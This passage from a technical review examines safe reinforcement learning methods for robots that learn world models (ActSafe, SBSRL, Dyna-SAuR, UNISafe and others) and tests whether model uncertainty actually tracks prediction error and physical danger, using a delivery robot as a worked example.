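$$P_n(\pi)=\max_{f\in\mathcal M_n}J_c(\pi,f).$$

A policy can join the safe set only if it is close enough to an existing member whose pessimistic cost is below the budget.

During the first stage of training, ActSafe does not use the task reward. It picks the policy in the safe set with the largest expected sum of $\lVert\sigma_{n-1}(s_t,a_t)\rVert$ over the episode, which measures the uncertainty along the policy's path. It computes this sum under whichever plausible model makes it largest, so the estimate of how much could be learned from each policy is optimistic. The new data reduce the uncertainty, which lowers the pessimistic costs, so more policies qualify as safe. In the second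 stage, ActSafe picks the policy in the safe set with the most reward.

As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy used in training has a true expected cost within the budget. They also prove that, after enough exploration, the final policy comes within a chosen margin $\epsilon$ of the best policy the safe set could reach in a given number of expansions. That reachable policy may not be the best overall. If the quickest route lies beyond a region that no chain of provably safe policies can cross, ActSafe will not find it.

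The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The agent starts with at least one safe policy, perhaps from a simulator or from recorded demonstrations.
- The environment's random noise is Gaussian.
- The true dynamics are smooth and belong to a known family of functions, with a bound $B$ on their norm, a measure of how sharply they can vary.
- The cost function is known and continuous, with a limit on how fast it can change.

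The last assumption excludes a cost function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a danger zone, though an engineer could replace the jump with a steep ramp. ActSafe also learns only the environment's dynamics, so someone still has to specify the cost function.

In the theorem, doubling the length of an episode multiplies the required number of exploration episodes by at least 64, and halving $\epsilon$ multiplies it by at least four. The rule for enlarging the safe set is also extremely strict. Suppose episodes have 500 steps with a cost of at most 1 per step, changing the action changes the next state by at most the same amount, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If a known policy leaves a margin of 1 in the budget, the rule admits only policies whose actions differ from it by less than about 0.0000004 on average. As and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is generally hard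 to evaluate when states and actions are continuous. They use it mainly to explain why an agent should reduce its uncertainty about policies that are already safe.

They tested a version with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that fits the theory, and a larger version built on Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model from images. They report that the first explored safely and efficiently, and that the second did well on hard exploration tasks in Safety Gym and another control benchmark, with significantly fewer constraint violations than competing methods. The larger version has no comparable proof, because nobody can search all the plausible models of a neural network for the worst one. Vignola and colleagues point out that such algorithms approximate this search with heuristics and so lose the original guarantee.

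### Checking a policy on sampled world models

Vignola and colleagues avoid the worst-case search by drawing a finite number of complete world models at random. Their algorithm, SBSRL, simulates the policy in each model and requires it to meet a slightly tighter budget in all of them. If at least one sampled model is close enough to the real environment, a policy that meets the tighter budget in every model also meets the original budget in the real environment.

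The number of samples needed follows from the chance $p$ that one random sample is close in every dimension. To have at least one close sample with probability $1-\delta$, the engineers need

$$M\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p)},\qquad p=e^{-d_x\left(\frac12B^2+\phi(\zeta)\right)}.$$

Here $d_x$ is the number of quantities in the state, $B$ is again the bound on the norm, now measured from a prior guess at the dynamics, and $\phi(\zeta)$ increases as the required closeness $\zeta$ decreases. For $\delta=0.05$ and small $p$, this is the rule of three again, $M\approx3/p$. With $B=1$ and $\phi(\zeta)=2$, a state with four quantities needs about 66,000 samples, and a state with eight needs about 1.5 billion. Vignola and colleagues describe the bound as conservative and report that far fewer samples produced safe policies in practice. They built a version with an ensemble of neural networks and tested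 it on Safety Gym tasks and a real robot. The evidence for the small sample counts comes from these tests, since the theorem doesn't cover counts that small.

ActSafe spends whole episodes gathering information and may earn little reward early on. SBSRL instead maximises reward from the start, but requires each trajectory to pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty. If the most rewarding safe policy already meets this requirement, the agent follows it unchanged.

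Both methods guarantee a limit on the *expected* cost of each episode's policy, but individual episodes can exceed it. With a budget of 0.01 and a cost of 1 per fall, the robot could still fall on about 1% of trips. It can't meet a budget of zero here because Gaussian noise has no upper limit and always has some chance of pushing the robot over an edge. SBSRL's proof also requires an initial policy that keeps its expected cost below the budget by a fixed margin under every model the engineers consider possible.

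### Treating uncertainty as failure

A safety filter works one action at a time. Engineers can attach it to almost any policy, though As and colleagues warn that a filter can make exploration arbitrarily bad. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, try to avoid this by retraining the filter as the agent collects data. An engineer must define which states are failures and supply some initial data, and their method, Dyna-SAuR, learns everything else.

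Dyna-SAuR trains an ensemble of world models and defines a set of state-action pairs that are both safe and well modelled:

$$\mathcal S_{\text{certain}}=\big\{(s,a):\ \mathbb H(\hat s')\le\lambda\ \text{ and } s \text{ is not a failure}\big\}.$$

The entropy $\mathbb H(\hat s')$ measures epistemic uncertainty about the predicted next state, and $\lambda$ is a threshold based on the training data. Driving onto new carpet and falling down the stairs both take the delivery robot out of this set.

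The set still includes infeasible states, such as when the robot is sliding towards the stairs on a familiar wet floor, or towards the carpet, and can't stop in time. The filter therefore has to intervene before the robot enters such a state.

### How the filter limits an action

In each state, the policy proposes an action $a$ and the filter sets a limit of the form $w\cdot a\ge b$. The robot takes the proposed action if it satisfies the limit, and otherwise takes the nearest action that does.

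A learned network produces the limit. In earlier work by other researchers, the network output $w$ and $b$ directly, which made learning harder because doubling both gives the same limit, and because many limits permit every action or none. In Dyna-SAuR the network instead outputs a single arrow $u$ with a length between 0 and 1, and sets

$$w=\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert_2},\qquad b=\big(2\lVert u\rVert_2-1\big)\lVert w\rVert_1.$$

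The direction of the arrow shows which actions are permitted, and a longer arrow permits fewer. Suppose the robot's only action is its acceleration $a$, from $-1$ for full braking to 1 for full power. If the arrow is $u=0.1$, the limit is $a\ge-0.8$, which forbids only the hardest braking. If $u=-0.9$, the limit is $a\le-0.8$, so the robot has to brake almost as hard as it can. If the policy proposes 0.5 under that second limit, the filter changes it to $-0.8$.

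A single limit can't always separate safe actions from unsafe ones. When the robot is heading for a pillar, swerving left or right may be safe while driving straight is not. No single limit can allow both swerves and forbid the path between them, so the filter has to rule out one of the swerves. Eisele and colleagues base this form on systems in which the action has a proportional effect on the motion, and leave more general systems to future work.

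Dyna-SAuR trains the filter by reinforcement learning inside the world model. The filter receives a reward of 1 for each step in the certain set. On leaving the set, it receives $-1/(1-\gamma)$ and the rollout ends. If the robot leaves after $T$ steps, the total discounted reward is

$$\frac{1-2\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, this is $-100$ for leaving at once, 0 for leaving after about 69 steps, and 100 for never leaving. Eisele and colleagues use the formula to turn the filter's estimated value into a lower bound on the expected time until the robot leaves the set. For example, a value of 50 guarantees an expected time of at least 138 steps if the estimate is accurate. However, a state also has a value of 50 if the robot has a 25% chance of leaving at once and otherwise never leaves, so a long expected time doesn't rule out a serious immediate risk.

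This reward alone does not favour permitting more than the safest few actions. Training therefore subtracts a penalty proportional to the length of $u$, so that the filter loosens its limit wherever it can without leaving the set.

### Practising on failed rollouts

The filter learns little from most imagined rollouts that start from ordinary states, because nothing goes wrong in them. Dyna-SAuR therefore starts many rollouts shortly before the point where an earlier one failed. No action helps one step before a fall, and almost any action helps several hundred steps before it, so the experimenters chose starting states in between. For CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole, they chose states 10 to 50 steps before the failure, hoping that the filter could still prevent it. For Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, they chose states 20 to 100 steps before the failure.

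Rollouts started from such states 30% of the time on CartPole and 45% on Walker. Most of the others started from states on highly rewarding trajectories, where an overcautious filter would hurt performance most. Only 5% on CartPole and 10% on Walker started from the task's ordinary starting states. Half of the rollouts used actions from the current policy with added noise, and the other half used noise alone, so that the filter also learned to handle a policy that behaves badly.

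When a rollout's total uncertainty exceeded a second threshold, training ended the rollout without counting it as a failure. This prevents the filter from learning that every long journey is dangerous just because small prediction errors add up.

Once the average length of imagined test episodes stops improving, the policy takes 40,000 filtered steps in the real environment. It also trains on filtered rollouts in the world model. Its reward falls by the size of each correction the filter makes, which encourages it to propose actions that the filter will accept. The new data improve the world model, so more state-action pairs fall below the threshold and a newly trained filter allows more actions. The policy and the filter both restart from random parameters in each round, so that behaviour learned from earlier data doesn't persist.

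### Failures after four million steps

In the CartPole task, the cart had to reach a position 4.1 units from the centre of a track that ended 4.8 units out, without letting the pole tilt more than about 24 degrees. In the Walker task, the walker had to move forward while keeping its height and the angle of its body within limits. Eisele and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds. They compared Dyna-SAuR with PPO-Lagrangian, with DH-RL, which learns a filter by interacting with a simulator, and with a similar world-model agent with no safety mechanism.

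Dyna-SAuR had at least two orders of magnitude fewer failures during training than all three, and at most one failure per seed on CartPole. It also earned the highest return of the safe methods on CartPole and about the same return as PPO-Lagrangian on Walker. The agent without a safety mechanism earned more on both tasks.

Those counts exclude failures that occurred while collecting Dyna-SAuR's initial data, which took 30,000 steps on CartPole and four million on Walker. The experimenters added noise to an existing controller's actions, replaced every second action with a random one, and applied no safety constraints. Episodes lasted at most 500 steps, so the Walker data came from at least 8,000 episodes.

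The comparison is still reasonably fair, because PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL took the same number of steps before their own failures began to count, and the agent without a safety mechanism received the same dataset. But the result shows only that Dyna-SAuR can keep failures low once it has this initial data, not while learning from scratch. The delivery robot's equivalent of the dataset would be 8,000 trips with half the actions chosen at random. Engineers could use old records instead, as Eisele and colleagues suggest, but records of careful driving would rarely contain the variety of actions the method requires. The filter can permit half of Walker's possible actions in a state only if the world model is accurate for all of them, and those actions have six dimensions.

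The experimenters also tested whether the model's predictions are accurate inside the certain set. On CartPole, they compared predictions from the first five world models of one run with the true next states, using two grids of 6,561 states each and 32 actions per state. Every prediction inside the set had an error below 0.01. The model was accurate over a considerably larger region than the set, so the threshold was stricter than necessary. This supports the method on CartPole, but the test covered only single steps, and a filter depends on predictions over many steps.

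Removing the compact arrow left the filter unable to learn to be both safe and useful. Removing the extra starting states increased failures on both tasks. Without the penalty on long arrows, the filter on CartPole still worked but became so strict that the policy earned less reward.

On CartPole, the certain set grew from a region around the starting position until it reached the distant goal, and the return rose with it. On Walker, the set also grew and the robot learned a walking gait absent from the initial data, but its return then stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues conclude that their approach is limited in how efficiently it can enlarge the set in high-dimensional spaces.

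### A filter that learns failures from images

Dyna-SAuR relies on an engineer's test for failure, such as a limit on the pole's angle. If a robot sees a stack of blocks only through a camera, the engineer has no such measurement to test. UNISafe, the filter of Seo and colleagues, instead learns to recognise failures from recorded steps that people or a script have labelled as failed or not. Its classifier maps the world model's compressed latent state $z$ to a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative for a failure and positive otherwise.

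UNISafe combines this margin with the world model's uncertainty $u$, which it measures by the Jensen-Rényi divergence and compares with a conformal threshold $\hat\epsilon$:

$$\tilde\ell(z,u)=\min\big\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\hat\epsilon-u)\big\}.$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets the scale of the second term. The combined margin is negative if either term is negative. Suppose the classifier labels a state safe with a margin of 0.8, but the uncertainty is 0.7 and the threshold is 0.5. With $\kappa=1$, the second term is $-0.2$, so the combined margin is negative and the filter treats the state as a failure.

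To find infeasible states, UNISafe solves a reachability equation. It resembles the update for PROCO's critic with the signs reversed, so a negative value means that the robot can no longer avoid a failure:

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,\tilde\ell(s)+\gamma\min\Big\{\tilde\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s')\Big\},$$

where $s$ now stands for the latent state together with its uncertainty, and $s'$ is the predicted next one. Leaving the discount aside, suppose a state has a margin of 0.8, and its two actions lead to states with values of $-0.2$ and 0.5. The robot can choose the second action, so the value is $\min(0.8,\,0.5)=0.5$. If both actions led to negative values, the state itself would have a negative value, although it is not yet a failure.

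As with PROCO, the discount factor determines how far ahead this works. If safe states have a margin of 1 and failures a margin of $-1$, the value turns negative at most four steps before an unavoidable failure with $\gamma=0.85$, but more than 6,900 steps before it with $\gamma=0.9999$. For the robot arm, the experimenters raised the factor from 0.85 to 0.9999 during training.

While the robot works, UNISafe predicts the result of each action that the policy proposes. If the value of the predicted state is above a small margin, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, a fallback policy chooses the action with the highest value. This is a larger intervention than Dyna-SAuR's, which moves the proposed action only as far as the limit requires. Seo and colleagues also describe a version that stops the robot and asks for help if even the fallback action is too uncertain, for example when the camera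 image looks very different from those in training.

### How much the uncertainty term adds

Seo and colleagues compared UNISafe with LatentSafe, an earlier filter that works the same way but ignores uncertainty. In one test, a simulated car had to avoid a round obstacle. The training data contained 1,000 expert trajectories that never entered the infeasible region, plus 50 random trajectories. LatentSafe misclassified 30% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting positions in which the car faced the obstacle, LatentSafe's fallback policy kept the car safe 63% of the time, compared with 82% for UNISafe's. Over all safe starting positions, the rates were similar, at 98% for LatentSafe and 97% for UNISafe.

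The experimenters then varied the number of random trajectories while keeping the 1,000 expert ones. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe states.

| Random trajectories | Recorded states that are failures | LatentSafe | UNISafe |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 79% | 93% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 84% | 93% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 75% | 92% |
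| 500 | 6.7% | 97% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 97% | 97% |

With no recorded failures, LatentSafe did no better than a filter that gives every state the same label. The uncertainty term helped most when recorded failures were rare and made no difference when they were plentiful. The set-up favours this term because the experts avoided exactly the dangerous region, so the dangerous states and the unfamiliar ones were nearly the same.

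The area beyond the edge of the car's map was unfamiliar but harmless. UNISafe would have treated it as a failure, so the experimenters used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty term there. An engineer could do the same for the new carpet, but only after deciding that the carpet is safe.

### Blocks and towers

In a harder test, a simulated robot arm with two cameras had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The filters learned from 3,000 trajectories, both safe and unsafe, and the experimenters tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions. An attempt counted as unfinished if time ran out before the arm succeeded or failed.

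| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, variance of the means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the unfiltered policy's failure rate, but one attempt in five still failed. Using the variance of the ensemble's means as the uncertainty measure reduced failures slightly further, but left more than a quarter of attempts unfinished. With another filter, which learned only from successful attempts and treated everything else as unfamiliar, 28% of attempts failed. Labelled failures were therefore useful even with an uncertainty estimate.

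The experimenters also tested a penalty in place of the filter. They trained a policy on the recorded data and subtracted half of the estimated uncertainty from its reward at each step. This policy failed in 63% of attempts. Adding UNISafe to it reduced failures to 26%, although safe successes rose only from 36% to 41% because many attempts ran out of time. In a version with blocks of different sizes, weights and friction, the filter reduced failures from 95% to 36% and raised safe successes from 5% to 41%. A policy penalised for uncertainty can still choose an uncertain action if the expected reward is high enough, while the filter blocks that action whatever the reward.

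A real robot arm had to pull a block out of a Jenga tower and place it on top. Of the 720 training trajectories, 90 ended in failure. The experimenters took 50 recorded sequences of movements that had toppled the tower and replayed them through each filter. The tower fell in 82% of replays with LatentSafe and 8% with UNISafe. UNISafe replaced 19% of the movements and LatentSafe 8%, even though LatentSafe had a stricter cut-off to compensate for its inflated estimates of safety.

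A replay keeps sending the recorded movements after the filter has changed the robot's position. The experiment therefore shows that UNISafe can prevent a collapse, but not how often the arm would finish the task. The tower's arrangement also stayed the same apart from small shifts in the blocks, and Seo and colleagues say that the model can't reliably filter actions on a tower with an entirely different arrangement. They also offer no guarantee for the whole system. A familiar prediction can still be wrong, and the reachability equation doesn't account for aleatoric uncertainty.

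### When caution prevents learning

All these methods involve a tradeoff between safety and learning. If the robot stays off the new carpet because its world model is uncertain there, it never collects the data that would reduce that uncertainty. A looser threshold would let it learn about the carpet, but would also let it enter uncertain places that are actually hazardous.

Suppose the uncertainty is 0.05 within the area the robot has already covered and rises by 0.1 for each metre beyond it. With a threshold of 0.25, the filter lets the robot go two metres further in each round of training, so it can explore a 20-metre corridor in ten rounds. With a threshold of 0.10, it advances half a metre per round and needs 40 rounds. At 40,000 steps per round, as in Dyna-SAuR, the first threshold requires 400,000 steps and the second 1.6 million. A threshold of 0.04 would be too low, because the filter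 would block the robot even within the area it has already covered.

A corridor has only one direction to explore, whereas Walker's state has 17 dimensions and its actions have another six. The data needed to expand the boundary in every direction grow very quickly with the number of dimensions, which probably contributed to the stall. Dyna-SAuR also does little to seek out the boundary. Its policy explores with random noise and loses reward whenever the filter corrects it, which discourages it from approaching the boundary. ActSafe instead explores the most uncertain places that it can prove safe, and Eisele and colleagues suggest this kind of active exploration as a possible improvement. UNISafe learns only once, from a fixed record, and Seo and colleagues leave safe exploration to future work.

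Exploring in small steps is safe only if the data near a hazard give some warning of it. On wet floors they often do, because the robot slips a little before it slips a lot, but near the open edge of the loading bay they don't, because the floor is level until it ends. A robot that advances half a metre per round would reach an edge 1.5 metres away in the third round, having recorded only level floor.

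The smoothness assumptions in ActSafe and SBSRL are meant to exclude such surprises, and the bound $B$ reflects how sharp a change the engineers consider possible. If they set $B$ too low, the real edge falls outside the set of plausible models and the guarantee no longer applies, with no sign of this in the data. Setting it high enough to allow for an edge anywhere widens the range of plausible models everywhere, so few policies pass the pessimistic test. In the four-quantity example, raising $B$ from 1 to 3 also increases the number of sampled world models required by SBSRL's bound, from 66,000 to about 590 billion.

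## Whether model uncertainty tracks danger

Filters such as UNISafe and Dyna-SAuR count an uncertain prediction as a failure, and some planners subtract uncertainty from the reward. Both methods assume that uncertainty rises with the world model's prediction error, and that prediction error rises near hazards. If the first assumption is false, the delivery robot gets no warning before acting on bad predictions. If the second is false, the robot avoids harmless places and may head for the stairs instead.

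### Imagined rollouts that return to familiar states

Berger and colleagues tested the first assumption on the world model used by Dreamer, which compresses camera images into a latent state. They trained it on four simulated control tasks, with five runs per task. For each run, they trained five small networks to predict the next latent state and measured how much the networks disagreed. They then generated 50-step rollouts from 1,000 random starting states per run. In some rollouts, the world model received a camera image at every step and used it to correct its latent state. In others, it received no images after the start, as when Dreamer trains a policy in imagination.

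To measure the true error, the experimenters trained another network to read the robot's body position from the latent state. They then ran the imagined actions in the simulator and compared the resulting positions with the ones the network had read. From each run, they picked the ten states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest, and started ten rollouts from each.

| Starting state | Disagreement without new images | True error without new images |
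|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Stays low | Grows |
| Unfamiliar | Starts high, then soon falls to the familiar level | Grows |

The paper presents these relations as plots, without correlation coefficients. When the world model received new images, its predictions from familiar states stayed accurate and those from unfamiliar states improved.

Disagreement falls because the imagined states drift back towards those in the training data. Suppose the delivery robot is 2 metres outside the area it has covered and is moving away at half a metre per step. A world model that pulls its predictions towards familiar states might halve the imagined distance at each step. After four steps the real robot is 4 metres outside the area, while the imagined robot is about 12 centimetres outside. If disagreement is proportional to the imagined distance, it has fallen by 94%, even though the prediction is now off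 by 3.9 metres. The ensemble receives only the imagined state, so its input doesn't show how far away the real robot is.

Models that predict physical quantities, such as joint angles and speeds, seem to fail more visibly. When Berger and colleagues started one of these models from an unfamiliar state on a similar running task, its predictions became unstable and its uncertainty was high. Earlier studies of such models also found that disagreement is informative about the error that accumulates over a rollout. But the direct comparison relies on plots of a few selected rollouts, and the paper describes it as an observation rather than a definitive finding.

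The drift also led the world model, when it received no new images, to consistently predict more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator, probably because the familiar states were mostly ones that a successful policy visits. Berger and colleagues did not measure predicted costs, but a robot with a record of mostly safe trips could underestimate danger for the same reason. They suspect the cause is how the model learns its latent space. If so, better uncertainty estimates alone would not fix the problem.

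### Evidence that uncertainty follows error

Another study of image-based models supports the first assumption. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and tested three warning signals. The first is how much the predicted latent state changes when it is turned into an image and compressed back into a latent state. The second is how much a prediction changes as the model refines it over several passes. The third is the variance among predictions that start from different random noise.

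Fast scenes raised all three signals, so each was divided by the amount of motion in the scene. On about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each signal had a correlation of about 0.80 with the rollout's error. The errors were concentrated in states with little training data.

Both findings can be true because Hansen and Wang compared sequences with one another, whereas Berger and colleagues followed the same rollouts over time. Uncertainty can correlate strongly with error across rollouts even if it falls within each rollout as error grows. Some of the correlation may also come from differences between the 200 tasks. An engineer could therefore use these signals to find situations that a world model handles badly, but low uncertainty at step 40 of an imagined rollout is weak evidence that the prediction at that step is right.

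Hansen and Wang also describe the model drifting towards familiar data before any rollout begins. Shown a maze that was absent from its training data, the model may place the agent and the goal correctly but reconstruct the walls of a maze it was trained on, so every later prediction is set in the wrong maze.

### A penalty that failed to prevent collisions

*Learning from World Feedback*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested whether avoiding uncertainty keeps a robot away from hazards. A simulated robot had to cross a 10-metre square arena with eight fixed obstacles and four moving ones. It sensed them with lidar, which measures distances with beams of light. At each step, a planner sampled 50 sequences of ten actions, predicted their results with a world model and chose the sequence with the lowest value of

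$$d_{\text{goal}}+\lambda R,$$

where $d_{\text{goal}}$ is the predicted distance to the goal at the end and $R$ is an estimate of risk. The full formula also has a small penalty for large actions.

The experiment kept the world model and planner fixed and changed only $R$. One version used disagreement about the next state. Another, the lidar margin, used the shortest distance to an obstacle along the path. Time to collision used the number of steps until the distance to an obstacle fell below 0.4 metres. The last version used a small network trained on about 50,000 recorded state-action pairs, each labelled by whether a collision followed. The table gives the share of 200 episodes that ended in a collision.

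| Weight $\lambda$ | Disagreement | Collision predictor | Time to collision | Lidar margin |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |

The paper also used AUC to measure how well three of the signals separated states with a collision from states without one. AUC is the chance that a signal gives a random collision state a higher score than a random collision-free state, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.60 for disagreement, 0.97 for the collision predictor and 1.00 for the lidar margin.

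The lidar margin had an advantage because it measures almost exactly what the simulator uses to define a collision, which is distance to an obstacle. It also requires a map of the obstacles and a person who knows that distance matters. The collision predictor is a fairer comparison because it learned from past collisions. It reduced collisions by just under half, which the paper wrongly calls an order-of-magnitude reduction.

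The increase from 26% to 34% could be due to chance. Treating the two sets of episodes as independent gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −1 to 17 percentage points. Both sets used the same layouts, so a paired test might narrow the interval, but the paper reports a paired test only between disagreement and the collision predictor. The penalty therefore fairly clearly didn't reduce collisions much, but the evidence that it caused more of them is weaker.

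More accurate predictions didn't reduce collisions much either. Training one world model on 400 episodes instead of 25 cut its average squared error by about 70% but lowered its collision rate only from 16% to 14%.

### Certain about a crash, unsure about an empty room

A world model learns to predict motion, and a crash can be very easy to predict. Once the robot has seen a moving obstacle, the model may predict the obstacle's path over the next second with little uncertainty. Its prediction of where the robot will stop on new carpet may be less certain, even though the carpet is harmless.

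The measurements in *Learning from World Feedback* fit this explanation. Across about 50,000 visited states, disagreement correlated only weakly (0.108) with closeness to an obstacle. The correlation was 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones, so disagreement was slightly lower when the robot was closer to a moving obstacle.

A penalty on disagreement can then make the planner choose a more dangerous route. Suppose the delivery robot can cross an empty lobby or squeeze past a moving trolley. The lobby route leaves it 2.0 metres from its goal, with a disagreement of 0.4 and a 1% chance of a collision. The trolley route leaves it 2.3 metres away, with a disagreement of 0.1 and a 30% chance of a collision. Without a penalty, the planner chooses the lobby. The scores are equal at $\lambda=1$. At $\lambda=5$ they are 4.0 for the lobby and 2.8 for the trolley, so the planner chooses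 the trolley route.

Whether prediction error rises near a hazard depends partly on how people collected the data. In UNISafe's car experiment, expert drivers avoided the dangerous area, so dangerous states were also unfamiliar and the uncertainty term helped a lot. In the navigation study, obstacles appeared at random positions in every episode, so the training data probably contained many states close to an obstacle. The assumption that error rises near hazards therefore suits a record of careful trips better than a record full of near misses, as long as the hazard is in a place the robot hasn't visited. The robot crosses the loading bay regularly, so a hazard there doesn't meet this condition.

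The navigation study covers one simulated setting with lidar. The robot couldn't observe everything that affected its surroundings, and a tiny change in position could turn a safe step into a crash. According to the paper, uncertainty penalties should work better when the robot observes the full state and the dynamics are smooth. The experiment on risk signals did not include camera images.

An older approach avoids the second assumption by measuring uncertainty about whether the robot will collide. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017), a network predicts the chance of a collision from the robot's state, its latest observation and a planned sequence of actions. The method trains several copies of the network on resampled data, 50 in simulation and five on a real robot, and raises the estimated risk when they disagree. Uncertainty about where the robot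 stops on an empty carpet would raise that estimate only if some copies predicted a collision there.

### Scoring the whole transition

Seo and colleagues anticipated part of the problem with drifting predictions. UNISafe scores the proposed action as well as the latent state, so it can flag the step where their predicted car jumps from the unfamiliar area back to safety.

That doesn't fully answer Berger and colleagues, whose ensembles also received both the state and the action. Two other features of UNISafe help. Its reachability equation scores a rollout by its worst step, so one uncertain step can count against the rollout even if every later step looks certain. It also starts each check from a new camera image, which limits drift while the robot is working. But UNISafe learns its safety values from imagined rollouts. If a rollout starts in a familiar state and the disagreement stays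 low while the error grows, the equation has no uncertain step to count against it.

### Widening the margin after a wrong prediction

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use errors that the robot has actually observed. At each step, their filter compares the latent state $\hat z_t$ that the world model predicted with the state $z_t$ that it infers from the next camera image. The distance between them, $e_t=\lVert z_t-\hat z_t\rVert$, is the latest prediction error. The filter draws a ball of radius $q$ around its next prediction and uses the lowest safety value inside it:

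$$\bar V(\hat z)=\min_{\lVert z-\hat z\rVert\le q}V(z).$$

If $\bar V$ is too low, a fallback policy takes over. The ball grows after large errors, so the filter accounts for worse outcomes and intervenes earlier.

Adaptive conformal inference sets the radius. Suppose the engineers accept errors outside the ball on 20% of steps. The radius starts at the 80th percentile of past errors, so $\alpha_1=0.2$, and the filter then applies the update

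$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\rho\,(0.2-m_t),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the latest error fell outside the ball and 0 otherwise. The next radius is the $(1-\alpha_{t+1})$ quantile of past errors. With the paper's step size of $\rho=0.05$, an error outside the ball lowers $\alpha$ by 0.04, which moves the radius from the 80th to the 84th percentile. An error inside the ball raises $\alpha$ by 0.01. The changes balance when one error in five falls outside.

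Unlike ordinary conformal prediction, this rule doesn't require new trips to resemble the old ones. With these settings, the share of errors outside the ball over $T$ steps is always within $17/T$ of 20%, or 3.4 percentage points over 500 steps. Cao and Bansal also limit the ball's size, because a very large ball contains latent states that could never occur, but this limit weakens the guarantee. With the settings from their simulated robot-arm test, errors could fall outside the ball on up to about 33% of 500 steps. This bound holds with only 95% probability, and only if new trips resemble those used for calibration. The guarantee also doesn't directly limit accidents, since an error can be harmful inside the ball or harmless outside it.

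### The wet floor and the ensemble

One of their tests resembles the delivery robot's wet floor. A simulated car entered a slippery zone that multiplied its speed by 1.5. The world model had trained only on ordinary ground. UNISafe's uncertainty was about the same inside and outside the zone, and stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The networks all predicted the ordinary speed, presumably because nothing in their input distinguished the slippery ground. The observed prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, and the new filter steered the car away in time.

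The experimenters then had a simulated robot arm place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under ordinary conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures and succeeded about as often as the other methods. When the experimenters changed the timing of the model's predictions or gave the model delayed images, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled. The new filter succeeded most often in these tests and had far fewer failures than two filters that didn't use ensemble disagreement.

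A real robot arm that had to tip a tomato into a bin replayed 20 failed and 20 successful movement sequences with each method in each of three conditions. UNISafe and the new filter both prevented many failures when the arm threw the tomato too hard. When images were delayed by ten frames, about two-thirds of a second, the best of the other methods prevented half as many failures as the new filter. Replays don't show whether a robot would finish its task, and 20 sequences of each kind per condition is a small sample.

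The new filter can respond only after a prediction has gone wrong. That may be early enough on a wet floor, but at the open edge of the loading bay, the first large error would come only with the fall.

### When the latent state leaves out the hazard

All of these filters depend on what the latent state contains. If it leaves out an obstacle, the predicted state and the state inferred from the camera may match perfectly until the robot hits the obstacle. Disagreement between the networks would also be low, because they can predict the next latent state without information about the obstacle.

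Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured what such gaps cost in unnecessary caution. They divided recorded steps into cells, each containing similar latent states and similar actions. If safe and unsafe steps share a cell, a filter that makes one decision per cell can't block the unsafe ones without blocking the safe ones too. The overlap is the share of safe steps that lie in such mixed cells:

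$$D_0=\frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j\ge1}a_j}{\sum_j a_j},$$

where cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe steps and $b_j$ unsafe ones.

Suppose one cell has 60 safe steps and no unsafe ones, another has 30 safe and 1 unsafe, and the last has 10 safe and 9 unsafe. Any filter of this kind has to block both mixed cells to catch all ten recorded unsafe steps, so it also blocks at least 40 of the 100 safe steps. The overlap is therefore 40%.

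The experiment used a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze. The input included the ball's position and speed, but a block that could be anywhere in the maze appeared only in the camera images. The experimenters compared latent states from an ordinary world model, a world model also trained on safety labels, and a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. They trained the same type of classifier on each and used conformal calibration to limit missed hazards to about 2%.

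| Measure | World model | World model with safety labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Hazards caused by the block that the filter missed | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Goals reached with the filter | 39% | 32% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. With the separate encoder, the contact rates fell to 6% and 1%.

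The ordinary world model's latent state contained almost no information about the block. The filter using this latent state was tested on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. It treated both scenes the same in every pair, refusing the push in 484 pairs and allowing it in 116. It still kept its overall miss rate within the limit of about 2%, because it caught enough of the other hazards to make up for the block. An engineer who checks only the overall miss rate wouldn't notice that the filter cannot detect one type of hazard.

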